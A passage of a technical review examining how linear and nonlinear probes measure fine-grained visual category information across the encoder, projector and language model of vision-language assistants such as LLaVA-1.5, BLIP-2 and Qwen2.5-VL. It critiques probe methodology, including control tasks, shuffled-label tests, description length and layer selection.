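LLaVA and Idefics2 lose 4 to 6 points whichever measure is used. Qwen2.5-VL improves even though its projector reshuffles the neighbours most, so a change of neighbours doesn't necessarily mean a loss. But its improvement shrinks to 2.5 points with the inner product, so most of it depends on the measure. The searches need no trained probe, which makes them a useful check on the probing results. However, they are affected by every difference between two pictures, including pose and background, while a probe can learn to ignore differences that don't help identify the species.

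Fine-tuning shows that losing category detail in the projector need not limit the answer much. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on fine-grained questions, it correctly named 85.60% of the birds, 86.49% of the dogs and 90.55% of the cars. Each figure exceeds the linear probe's accuracy both before and after the projector. Provided the encoder stayed frozen, as it does in LLaVA's standard training, the projected vectors must contain more category detail than the probe could find. Starting the fine-tuning from the projector retrained on category names raised the three results by only 0.72, 1.09 and 1.18 points.

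Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) went further in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, questioning whether the projector has much to do with recognition. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on 17 leaf diseases, 47 textures, 23 skin diseases and 4 kinds of humanitarian crisis image. For each set, they trained a small multi-layer classifier on the projected vectors and compared its predictions with the model's answers to a question that listed the categories. They repeated this after fine-tuning the projector alone, and again after fine-tuning the projector and language model together. Scores are macro-averaged F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

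| Image set | Classifier and answer, original | Classifier and answer, projector fine-tuned | Classifier and answer, both fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.57, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.60 |
| Textures | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.62, 0.74 |
| Skin diseases | 0.31, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.49 |
| Humanitarian | 0.75, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.80 |

In the original model, the classifier outperforms the stated answers on every set, so the projected vectors contain detail that the answers don't reflect. Fine-tuning improves the answers every time, but the classifier gets worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that it is the language model that recognises the categories, even when its weights stay fixed.

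Their experiment doesn't measure how much detail the projector loses, because they trained no matching classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier's score is also a poor measure of how much detail the projected vectors contain. After joint fine-tuning, the model's answers on skin diseases scored 0.49 and the classifier scored 0.25, even though both used the same projected vectors. The projector may have rearranged the detail into a form that the language model can use better than the classifier can.

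### Losses in the language model

The evidence for a large loss comes from Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*. They trained linear probes on the averaged output of each of three components, the encoder, the projector and the language model, then compared all three with the stated answer. They asked the model to name the central object in each picture from a list of possible names. The language models in the table have about 7 billion parameters.

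| Model | Image set | Encoder | Projector | Language model | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Stanford Dogs | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CUB | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Stanford Dogs | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CUB | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| BLIP-2 | Stanford Dogs | 93.6 | 92.0 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| BLIP-2 | CUB | 92.0 | 93.2 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
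| InstructBLIP | Stanford Dogs | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| InstructBLIP | CUB | 92.2 | 94.0 | 60.7 | 13.0 |

These tests are much easier than the full collections. The appendix lists only 15 dog breeds and 15 bird species (including three albatrosses and four auklets), so random guessing would be right about 6.7% of the time. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, got 11.6% of the dogs and 7.7% of the birds right without any pictures. LLaVA's 19.9% on dogs is only about 8 points higher than Vicuna's score.

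LLaVA-1.5 loses 72.0 points on dogs between the encoder and the stated answer. It loses 3.2 of them in the projector, 62.8 in the language model and 6.0 in the final step from probe to answer. On birds it loses 4.9 points in the projector and 53.2 in the language model, but the stated answer is half a point better than the probe, a difference of two pictures out of 400. If these probes are right, almost no hidden knowledge of the bird species is left to recover at the end of the language model.

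The projector losses are fairly close to the 3.1 points on dogs and 6.6 on birds that Yu and colleagues measured. The two BLIP models lose at most 1.6 points at this stage and gain slightly on birds, so the loss isn't common to all projectors.

Broad categories survive much better. On Pascal VOC, with 15 classes such as bicycle, cat and chair, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 95.8% after the projector, 91.1% after the language model and 90.2% in the stated answer. A language model that preserved the kind of object but discarded the breed would produce this pattern.

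There are good reasons to doubt that the loss is so large. Zhang and colleagues' probe on the same LLaVA-1.5 sorted cars into 196 classes with 82.8% accuracy, and the two groups may have averaged over different tokens. Tan and colleagues found about the same accuracy after the encoder, the projector and the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A low result is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a probe can fail because it uses the wrong tokens or has too few training pictures. Chandhok and colleagues had 500 training pictures for the birds, about 33 per species, but the number of pictures is probably not the main problem, since Zhang and colleagues' flower probe did well with 20 per category.

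The results for the two BLIP models are also hard to reconcile with a steady loss of fine detail. BLIP-2's probe does much better on dogs than on birds, and InstructBLIP's does the reverse. Both models start with more than 90% on both sets, and they have the same kind of encoder and projector. Something other than the detail in the pictures seems to affect how well these probes do.

Chandhok and colleagues also tried larger language models on the dog pictures. LLaVA-NeXT's probe accuracy was 37.5% with 7 billion parameters, 37.0% with 13 billion and 51.3% with 34 billion, while the accuracy of its stated answers rose from 31.0% to 36.9% and then 49.4%. In LLaVA-1.5, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised probe accuracy from 25.9% to 37.3% and answer accuracy from 19.9% to 30.6%. InstructBLIP gained more than LLaVA-1.5 from the same increase in size, with probe accuracy rising from 28.5%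 to 46.2% and answer accuracy from 12.0% to 26.8%.

Larger models do better, but even the 34-billion-parameter model loses 35.6 points of accuracy between the projector and the output. Its probe accuracy and answer accuracy differ by only 1.9 points. Accuracy after the projector barely changed with size in LLaVA-NeXT, so the improvement must come from the language model. A larger language model may preserve more information about the breed, or it may be better at working out the name, which the probe then detects.

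*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) finds that visual detail first increases and then declines across the language model's layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the vectors that attention copies from the image tokens to later positions became better at outlining objects up to layers 14 and 15, then got steeply worse. The best of them scored 54.6 at outlining ImageNet objects, compared with 51.1 for the projector's output and 59.1 for the SigLIP encoder before multimodal training. The language model therefore recovered some, but not all, of the detail missing from its input.

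Outlining an object is a different task from naming its breed. A late decline also need not harm the answer, because the last token can gather visual detail from the image tokens in the middle layers, before that detail fades. A probe on the image tokens after the last layer could then underestimate the detail available to the model for its answer.

Chandhok and colleagues blame the joint training of the projector and language model, which included very few examples of narrow categories, rather than a lack of category knowledge in the language model. By their count, only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples, or about 1,100, concern dog breeds. Ghosh and colleagues found that training the language model along with the projector in the first stage, instead of the projector alone, raised fine-grained accuracy by 5.5 points without harming general scores. This training could have taught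 the language model to preserve more visual detail, or to connect detail it already had to the right names.

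## The case that a successful probe does not show what the model knows

Researchers who blame the naming step and those who blame a loss of detail both treat probe accuracy as a measure of what a model contains. Sceptics accept that probes on LLaVA-1.5 usually pick the right category, but they doubt that this shows what the model contains. Their arguments come mostly from work on language models, where researchers used probes to look for properties such as a word's part of speech.

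### The information was already in the pixels

Information theory has a measure of how much a vector reveals about a category. For a category Y and a hidden state h, the mutual information is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the category before seeing h, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 120 equally common dog breeds, H(Y) is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If h determines the breed, H(Y | h) is zero and the mutual information is also about 6.9 bits.

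The model computes h from the picture X, and a computation can't add information about the breed that X lacked. This rule is called the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h)

A dog expert can name the breed from the photograph, so the pixels already contain that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) proved a stronger result for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT learned in training.

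Likewise, two different photographs will almost never produce identical hidden states, rounding aside. The hidden states of nearly any network, including one with random weights, therefore contain information about the breed, as does the image file.

Networks can differ in how easily a classifier can extract the category, as Pimentel and colleagues found in their experiments. They estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages and compared the results with those for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors identify both the word and its context, so in theory they can't contain less information than fastText's. Yet BERT's estimate was higher in only five of the languages, because the probes had limited training data and couldn't extract everything. Since a probe can only give a lower bound on the information, Pimentel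 and colleagues recommend the most powerful probe available, which goes against the usual preference for linear ones.

Most people who use linear probes want to know how easily information can be extracted, so the objection affects how they word their conclusions more than what they measure. Linear readability is a real constraint, because a linear classifier would do very badly at identifying dog breeds from raw pixels, even though the pixels contain all the information needed. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal whether later parts of a system can easily use the information. In a vision-language assistant, the output layer uses the last hidden state, and it is also linear.

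An assistant's output layer has to separate word pieces, not the categories that a probe separates. Alain and Bengio found that categories were easier to separate in the deeper layers of image classifiers, and attributed this to the last layer, which has to separate those categories linearly. Training requires an assistant to separate beagles from other categories in this way only to the extent that its training text calls for the word "beagle". If a probe finds beagles easy to separate in a model that rarely had to name them, the separation probably comes from the vision encoder.

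### What the probe learns from its labels

Each hidden state of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for the 1,000 ImageNet categories has about 4.1 million weights. Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights on 1.28 million labelled photographs, whereas LLaVA answered a one-line question with no examples.

One of their results suggests that this training matters. LLaVA's stated answers were much better for categories whose names occurred often in its own training data, but the probe's accuracy showed no relation to this frequency. Zhang and colleagues explain that ImageNet has about the same number of pictures in each category, so training the probe on it evens out the differences. A sceptic would agree, and would add that when LLaVA's training data hardly mentioned a category, the probe learned from the labelled pictures what LLaVA had little chance to learn.

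Suppose someone swaps two names in the labels, so that every beagle is labeled a basset hound and every basset hound a beagle. A new probe will learn these labels just as well, because training only has to exchange two rows of W. It would learn invented names or numbers equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model connects pictures of beagles with the word "beagle".

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with image networks trained on unlabelled pictures supports the same conclusion. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of a photograph, without using any names. The text used to train LLaVA's language model, by contrast, almost certainly included the word "beagle". It is unclear whether the model connects the word with the right pictures, and the probe could score the same either way.

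However, labels alone can't produce a high score. Zhang and colleagues also trained a flower probe on the hidden state at the first position, which comes before the image tokens and so contains nothing about the picture. It was right 0.7% of the time, about as often as random guessing among 102 flowers.

The baseline probe on the CLIP encoder and the probe on LLaVA learn from the same labelled pictures, so the labels can't explain the difference between their scores. But the LLaVA probe is more powerful. It has at least four times as many weights, because CLIP's vectors have at most 1,024 numbers.

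The comparison measures how much readable detail gets through the language model, but not whether the model has learned anything about the categories. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so detail from the encoder can reach the last layer without affecting the answer.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Alain and Bengio likened a probe to a thermometer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare it to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. A probe's accuracy similarly depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the information in the model's representations. They devised control tasks to measure that ability.

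A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that a probe can learn only by memorising. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe reads the vector for a word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was given a verb tag, every "dog" in the training and test texts counted as a verb. The probe can do well on the test text because words from the training text recur there. If 96 of every 100 test words also occur in the training text, a probe that has memorised every training word's tag gets those 96 right and guesses the rest.

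Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The vectors came from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second memorises so well that its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. This favours the linear probes that most vision-language studies use, although the linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

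Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity as a measure, pointing out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective one, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that a model's vectors can't contain the answers to a random task. A vector that identifies a word does, in a sense, contain them, because the word determines the tag.

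Control tasks are hard to transfer to pictures because they need a unit that recurs in the training and test data, as words do. If a probe has to sort photographs of 120 dog breeds into ten groups, such as terriers and hounds, the breed can serve as that unit, and the control task assigns each breed to one of the groups at random. A probe that scores 95% on the real groups and 80% on the random ones has a selectivity of 15 points. Much of its success could come from recognising each breed and memorising its group.

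When the task is to identify the breed, the only smaller unit is the individual dog. Giving each breed another breed's name would rearrange the probe's rows, so the selectivity would be zero for any probe. But Hewitt and Liang's worry is less serious here because, unless the collections contain duplicates, the test photographs are new and a probe can't classify them by remembering the training photographs.

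### The shuffled-label control

Chandhok and colleagues ran what they call a control task, citing Hewitt and Liang. They shuffled the labels and trained probes to predict them from the outputs of LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, projector and language model. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Projector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 15.5 |
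| Dog breeds | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Spatial position | 25.0 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Counting | 25.0 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 9.0 |

Chandhok and colleagues take the low scores as support for their method. They reason that a probe which fails on random labels must owe its success on the real labels to the model's vectors. But no probe could have passed this test. If each new picture has a random label from C equally likely categories, then

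accuracy = Σ_c P(probe picks c) × 1/C = 1/C

because the probabilities of the probe's picks add up to 1. With 15 breeds the result is 6.7%, for a linear probe or an enormous network, and for CLIP's vectors or raw pixels.

Hewitt and Liang assign a random tag to each word, and the word keeps that tag when it appears again in the test text. They explicitly distinguish this method from randomising the labels example by example. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks without this distinction, as assigning random labels to inputs.

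A probe's capacity to memorise would show up in its accuracy on the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained their flower probe on 2,040 pictures, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Unless some of these hidden states are linear combinations of others, every possible labelling of the training pictures has a matrix W that produces it. The probe could therefore memorise a random labelling and still score only about 1% on new pictures.

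The shuffled-label test can catch mistakes, such as test pictures being included in the training set with their labels. Two of the scores look odd. The 15.5% for broad categories is more than twice the guessing rate, but uneven category sizes could explain it, since a probe that always picks the most common category scores that category's share. The 9.0% for counting is harder to explain. With 2,160 test scenes and four equally common answers, random labels should produce a score within about two points of 25%. Either some counts were much rarer than others, or something went wrong in the shuffling.

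### Untrained networks and description length

Probing an untrained network is more informative, because a study can fail this check. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's basic word vectors but put an untrained network on top of them. A linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. By accuracy alone, training these layers seemed to make almost no difference. The gap in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 points for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers. Hewitt and Liang also report that Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had earlier found that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had less training data.

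Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this idea into a measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors for n examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K categories. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is the description length:

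L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)

The sum runs over the labels after the first t₁, and pᵢ is the prediction of the latest probe. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code.

For the 2,040 training pictures of flowers, the first 204 labels, two per species on average, take 6.67 bits each to encode, or 1,361 bits in total. If a probe trained on those labels with one set of vectors gives the correct species a probability of 0.8 for each remaining picture, the other 1,836 labels take 0.32 bits each, and the total is about 1,950 bits. If the probability is only 0.1 with a second set of vectors, those labels take 3.32 bits each, and the total is about 7,460. A probe trained on all 2,040 pictures might reach 96% accuracy with either set, but the species are much easier to learn from the first.

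Voita and Titov used the measure on ELMo to compare real tags with random tags, and trained layers with untrained ones. The two kinds of comparison used different texts and probes, so the table's rows should be compared only within each pair.

| Probed vectors | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Description length (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic word vectors | Real tags | 93.7 | 173 |
| Basic word vectors | Random tags | 96.3 | 302 |
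| First layer | Real tags | 97.5 | 96 |
| First layer | Random tags | 91.9 | 515 |
| First layer, trained | Real tags | 97.8 | 192 |
| First layer, untrained | Real tags | 95.7 | 294 |

On the basic word vectors, the probe did better on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight of them, while description length was right for all ten. A second version of the measure, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, gave similar results.

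The corresponding test for a vision-language assistant would keep the encoder and projector, give the language model random weights and train the same probe again. If accuracy on ImageNet stayed close to the trained model's 77%, the original result would be little evidence of what the language model had learned, because random layers would pass on the encoder's detail nearly as well. A much shorter code for the trained model than for the randomized one would suggest that training had made the categories easier to read. The model still might not have learned their names, since SimCLR's vectors can also give short codes and SimCLR is trained without names.

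### Checks in studies of vision-language models

Zhang et al. and Chandhok et al. both report encoder baselines, but neither reports results for an untrained network or measurements of description length. Zhang et al. also report no control task.

The flower probe comes closest to a test with few labels, since it had only 20 training pictures per species. Its high accuracy means the species must be fairly easy to separate in LLaVA's hidden states. The probe on CLIP's output did slightly better with the same pictures, which suggests that the species are easy to separate mostly because of the encoder.

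A probe can also succeed by picking up something that tends to accompany the category. Chandhok and colleagues replaced the objects in everyday photographs with silhouettes. A probe on LLaVA-1.5's language model identified 45.7% of the objects against the original background, but only 23.3% against plain white. The background helps when the object is hard to make out, but it matters less in ordinary pictures, where removing it raised the same probe's accuracy from 68.7% to about 74%.

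A good control for this problem keeps the suspect clue and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for language models. Its probes take hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether transplanting a state into another run will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so position is the only useful clue left. All 50 probes in the main results score higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

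With birds, one could shuffle the species labels among photographs with the same kind of background. If a probe did as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it would be recognising backgrounds such as water and sky.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) dealt with a similar problem through its choice of test pictures. The study trained probes on two newer assistants, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, to tell whether a construction worker was near an excavator or far from it. Each of 355 scenes came in two versions that differed only in where the worker stood. The study kept both versions of a scene in the same data split, so no probe was tested on a scene it had seen in training. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored 0.82 and 0.91.

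Even with this precaution, Zhou treats a good score only as evidence that the information is available, citing Hewitt and Liang, and Belinkov. To find out whether the models used it, Zhou had to intervene on their hidden states and see whether the answers changed.

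## Which tokens and layers the probe reads

Two groups probed LLaVA-1.5 at the output of its language model and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues' flower probe scored 2.4 points below its encoder baseline, while Chandhok and colleagues' dog probe scored 66 points below its encoder baseline.

### Comparing the two protocols

| | Flower probe | Dog probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens averaged | All image and text tokens of the prompt | "Output response tokens" |
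| Question | What type of object is in the photo? | Which listed name fits the central object, in one word? |
| Names listed in the question | None | All 15 |
| Categories | 102 | 15 |
| Training pictures | 2,040 (20 per flower) | 1,500 (100 per breed) |
| Test pictures | 6,149 | 1,300 |
| Training method | Adam, learning rate 0.001, 500 passes, best validation result | Logistic regression, no optimiser or length given |
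| Accuracy | 96.2% | 25.9% |

The number of categories and the number of training pictures can't explain the conflict, because both should have helped the dog probe.

Poor fitting is a possible explanation, but it would have to affect only narrow categories read from the language model's output. A short training run might pick up the large differences between a bicycle and a cat but miss the small ones between two hounds. However, the same method reached 88.7% on the projector's output for the same dogs, and 91.1% on the language model's output for broad categories.

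The wording of the question doesn't change the hidden states of the image tokens, because those tokens can't attend to the question. If both groups had averaged over the whole prompt, the list of breeds would not have affected most of the vectors in the average.

The choice of tokens is the most likely explanation. Chandhok and colleagues describe the language model's output as a table with one row per token, and they average the rows into a single vector. The "output response tokens" in this table could be every token the language model processes or only those in the generated reply.

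### Signs that the dog probe used the reply

If the dog probe used only the reply, its input was the hidden states of a word or two, such as "chihuahua". The hidden state at each word's position is used to predict what comes next, perhaps the rest of the name or the end of the reply. That prediction requires little of the detail that distinguishes one breed from another, so a probe on these states might recover little more than the word the model had already written.

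The probe's accuracy would then be close to that of the stated answer, and for the LLaVA models it usually is. On birds, the two differed by half a percentage point for LLaVA-1.5. On object counting, they were equal for each model, at 81.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 81.2% for LLaVA-NeXT. These matches are suggestive but not decisive, because a real loss of information inside the language model would also make the two accuracies similar.

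Chandhok and colleagues told the LLaVA models to answer in one word, but 14 of the 15 bird names have more than one. The names end in only six words: albatross, ani, auklet, blackbird, bobolink and bunting. If the model always wrote the correct one of these words and the probe could recover nothing else, the probe could get at most one species per word right. With equally common species, its accuracy could not exceed 6/15, or 40%. LLaVA-1.5's probe reached 34.1%, slightly below this limit.

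Neither InstructBLIP nor BLIP-2 got the one-word instruction. InstructBLIP reached 60.7% on the same birds and BLIP-2 reached only 20.5%, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

The ImageNet results also make a large loss of breed detail unlikely. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and Zhang and colleagues' probe correctly classified 77.1% of all ImageNet pictures. If it had classified only 25.9% of the dogs correctly, it would have needed about 84% accuracy on everything else, close to the 85.2% that the encoder baseline reached on the full collection.

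Researchers could settle the matter by running LLaVA-1.5 on the 2,800 dog photographs with both questions and saving the last layer's hidden states at every position, including the reply. They would then train identical probes on the averaged image tokens, the averaged question tokens, the last token before the reply and the averaged reply tokens. If only the probe on the reply did badly, the breed information would still be present when the model starts to answer, and the two groups would have measured different things. If the probe on the last token before the reply also scored about 26%, the language model would have lost that information before answering. The experiment would take 5,600 runs of the model, compared with 1.28 million for the ImageNet probe's training pictures.

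### Accuracy at single positions

Zhang and colleagues trained ten probes, each on a single token position after LLaVA-1.5's last layer. The flower probe on position 0, the first token, could do no better than chance because that token comes before the image.

| Position | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 17.1 |
| 200 | 18.1 |
| 300 | 25.0 |
| 400 | 25.8 |
| 500 | 23.7 |
| 600 | 52.9 |
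| Third from last | 84.0 |
| Second from last | 85.8 |
| Last | 94.5 |
| Average of all positions | 96.2 |

They leave the explanation to future research, but the way attention works accounts for much of the pattern. In each layer, attention adds this weighted sum at position p:

aₚ = Σ wₚq vq, for all q ≤ p

Here vq is a vector computed from the hidden state at position q, and the weights wₚq add up to 1. The last three positions belong to the marker that opens the model's reply, which is the same text for every photograph, so any information about the flower at those positions must have arrived through attention.

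Access to more of the image does not always make the probe more accurate, though. Position 500 comes after more than four-fifths of the image tokens, yet the probe is slightly less accurate there than at positions 300 and 400. This may be because LLaVA's training penalises only errors in the reply. Such training favours collecting evidence about the species at the last position, where the model picks the first word of its answer, but not particularly at the image tokens.

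Position 600 is near the boundary between the picture and the question, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which side it is on. If it is in the question, the jump from 23.7% to 52.9% marks the point where text tokens start to receive information from the picture.

The high accuracy of the average may look odd when single image tokens do so badly, since image tokens make up more than nine-tenths of it. But averaging removes noise. Suppose each image token's hidden state is the sum of a weak signal s, which depends on the species, and random noise of size σ. If the noise is independent between tokens, the average of 576 tokens still contains s, but its noise is only

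σ / √576 = σ / 24

Neighbouring patches look alike, so their noise isn't really independent and the true benefit is smaller.

The probe's 96.2% accuracy on the image tokens' final hidden states overstates what the model can use for its answer, because those states have no effect on the first word. The 94.5% accuracy at the last position better measures what is available when the model picks that word. By this measure, the error rate rises from 1.4% at the encoder to 5.5%, rather than 3.8%.

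### Question tokens as a summary of the picture

Text tokens that follow an image can collect a lot of visual information from it. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe about 80 everyday photographs, first normally and then with attention blocked between chosen groups of tokens. They blocked attention by adding minus infinity to the attention scores, which makes the attention weights zero. GPT-4 listed the objects in each photograph's two descriptions and compared the lists to give an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the new description omits or invents objects. Because GPT-4 matched objects imprecisely, scores reached only about 0.8 even when the blocking had little effect.

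When the generated tokens could not attend to the image tokens at all, the score was still 0.4. The model could get visual information only from the question tokens ("describe the image"), which had attended to the image earlier. For one photograph, it still mentioned the pigeons but missed the bagel one of them was standing on. When Kaduri and colleagues instead kept the question tokens from attending to the image tokens, the score fell to zero. The model often replied that it had no access to an image, so this result may partly reflect a refusal to answer rather than missing information.

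In another test, Kaduri and colleagues kept only the hidden states of the question tokens and asked new yes-or-no questions about the pictures. Accuracy on whether a person was a named celebrity was 70.0%, compared with 83.2% for the full model and 50% for guessing. Accuracy on landmarks was 64.9%, compared with 90.4% for the full model. Adding the 2% of image tokens that received the most attention raised accuracy to 77.9% on celebrities and 71.9% on landmarks. The question tokens evidently hold some information about identity, but much of the detail remains in the image tokens. A probe on question tokens alone could therefore underestimate the information the model can use.

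Information moves from the picture to the text mainly in the middle layers. InternVL2's descriptions were almost as good as usual when image tokens could influence other tokens only in layers 20 to 40 of 80. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same pattern but needed about half its layers (4 to 20).

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found a similar shift in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In their puzzles, a model must choose a valid combination of items shown on cards. The researchers changed an irrelevant card so that the model failed a puzzle it had solved, then copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the states at image positions in the first layer produced a valid answer 96 percentage points more often than copying from an unrelated puzzle. By the 25th of the 36 layers, this advantage had fallen to 37 points. Copying the states at text positions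 gave no advantage in the earliest layers but a 36-point advantage in the 25th.

A probe on image tokens and a probe on text tokens can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. In an early layer, a low score on text tokens may only mean that the category information has not reached them yet.

### Hidden states and word scores

More information can be lost when the output layer turns the last hidden state into word scores. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much remains in three newer assistants. The images were 2,400 computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, plus blurred and noisy versions of each. The models had to give one-word answers to questions of the form "Is there a blue sphere in the image?"

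Small nonlinear probes then predicted properties of the object in question. Some used hidden states, and others used only the scores of the highest-scoring words at the start of the answer. In practice, the top two words were "yes" and "no". The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models.

| Model | Property | Guessing | Hidden state, best layer | Top 2 word scores | Top 30–40 word scores |
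|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Colour | 12 | 83 | 16 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL | Material | 50 | 83 | 52 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL | Size | 50 | 89 | 59 | 76 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Colour | 12 | 80 | 16 | 79 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Material | 50 | 78 | 52 | 70 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Size | 50 | 85 | 55 | 74 |

A probe can recover almost nothing about colour from the scores for "yes" and "no", but it can recover about as much from a few dozen word scores as from the best hidden state. For material and size, some of the information is missing even from those few dozen scores. How much information a model seems to have lost depends heavily on which values the probe reads, even within a single run.

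The colour results need caution because the question often mentions the colour, so a probe could get "blue" from the text alone. Fedzechkina and colleagues checked this by separating properties the question mentioned from those it did not. The probes recovered both kinds from the word scores, though they did better on the mentioned ones. The study doesn't test fine-grained names, and a dog breed may be harder to recover than a colour.

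The study also reports a misleadingly low probe score. When the probe read about fifteen times as many word scores as in the last column, its accuracy on colour in Qwen3-VL fell from 84% to 12%, the same as guessing. The larger set includes all the scores in the smaller one, so it can't contain less information. The probe must have failed to learn from so many inputs with the available training data.

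### Choosing among layers

Zhang's and Chandhok's groups probed only the last layer of the language model. Many other researchers probe every layer and report the best result, as Fedzechkina and colleagues did for hidden states. Reporting the best result tends to inflate accuracy, because a layer may score highest partly by chance.

Choosing the layer with the best test result inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose a model has 33 layers and none contains anything useful for a two-way choice, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. With 100 test pictures, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 33 results would average about 60%. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers usually give similar results. It also shrinks with more test pictures, to at most about half a point with 50,000. Choosing among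 layers could easily explain a difference of a few points in a small study, but not one as large as the 67 points between the best hidden state and the top two word scores for colour in Qwen3-VL.

Nested selection avoids the problem by keeping the pictures that choose the layer separate from those that test it. Dai and colleagues used it to predict from the last prompt token whether a model would solve a puzzle. With 400 puzzles of a given size, the procedure runs as follows:

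1. Divide the puzzles into five groups of 80 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 320 into four groups. For every layer, train a probe on three groups and test it on the fourth, until each group has served as the test.
3. Choose the layer with the best average result and train a new probe there on all 320 puzzles.
4. Test this probe once on the 80 puzzles set aside.
5. Repeat the process with each of the other four groups set aside, and average the five results.

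Dai and colleagues chose the layer without using the puzzles in the final test, so the test score isn't inflated by picking whichever layer happened to do best on them. They repeated the whole procedure with five random divisions of the puzzles for most of their models.

The consistency of the layers chosen across the five rounds also indicates how reliable the "best layer" is. When Gemma-3-12B received four-item puzzles as text, the chosen layers in one run were 27, 27, 27, 27 and 26, and the probe scored 0.893 (guessing would score 0.5). With eight items, the same model's probe scored only 0.537, and the chosen layers were 26, 17, 44, 7 and 7. A plot of all the layers for the harder puzzles would still have shown a peak, but its location would have meant very little.

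## Comparing the probe with the stated answer on equal terms

When Zhang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 what was in a photo, the model didn't have the list of categories or the labelled pictures that the probe had. Part of the 54.3-point gap on ImageNet must therefore come from the probe's advantages. To find out how much, researchers can give the model the list, the labelled pictures, or both.

### Giving the model the list

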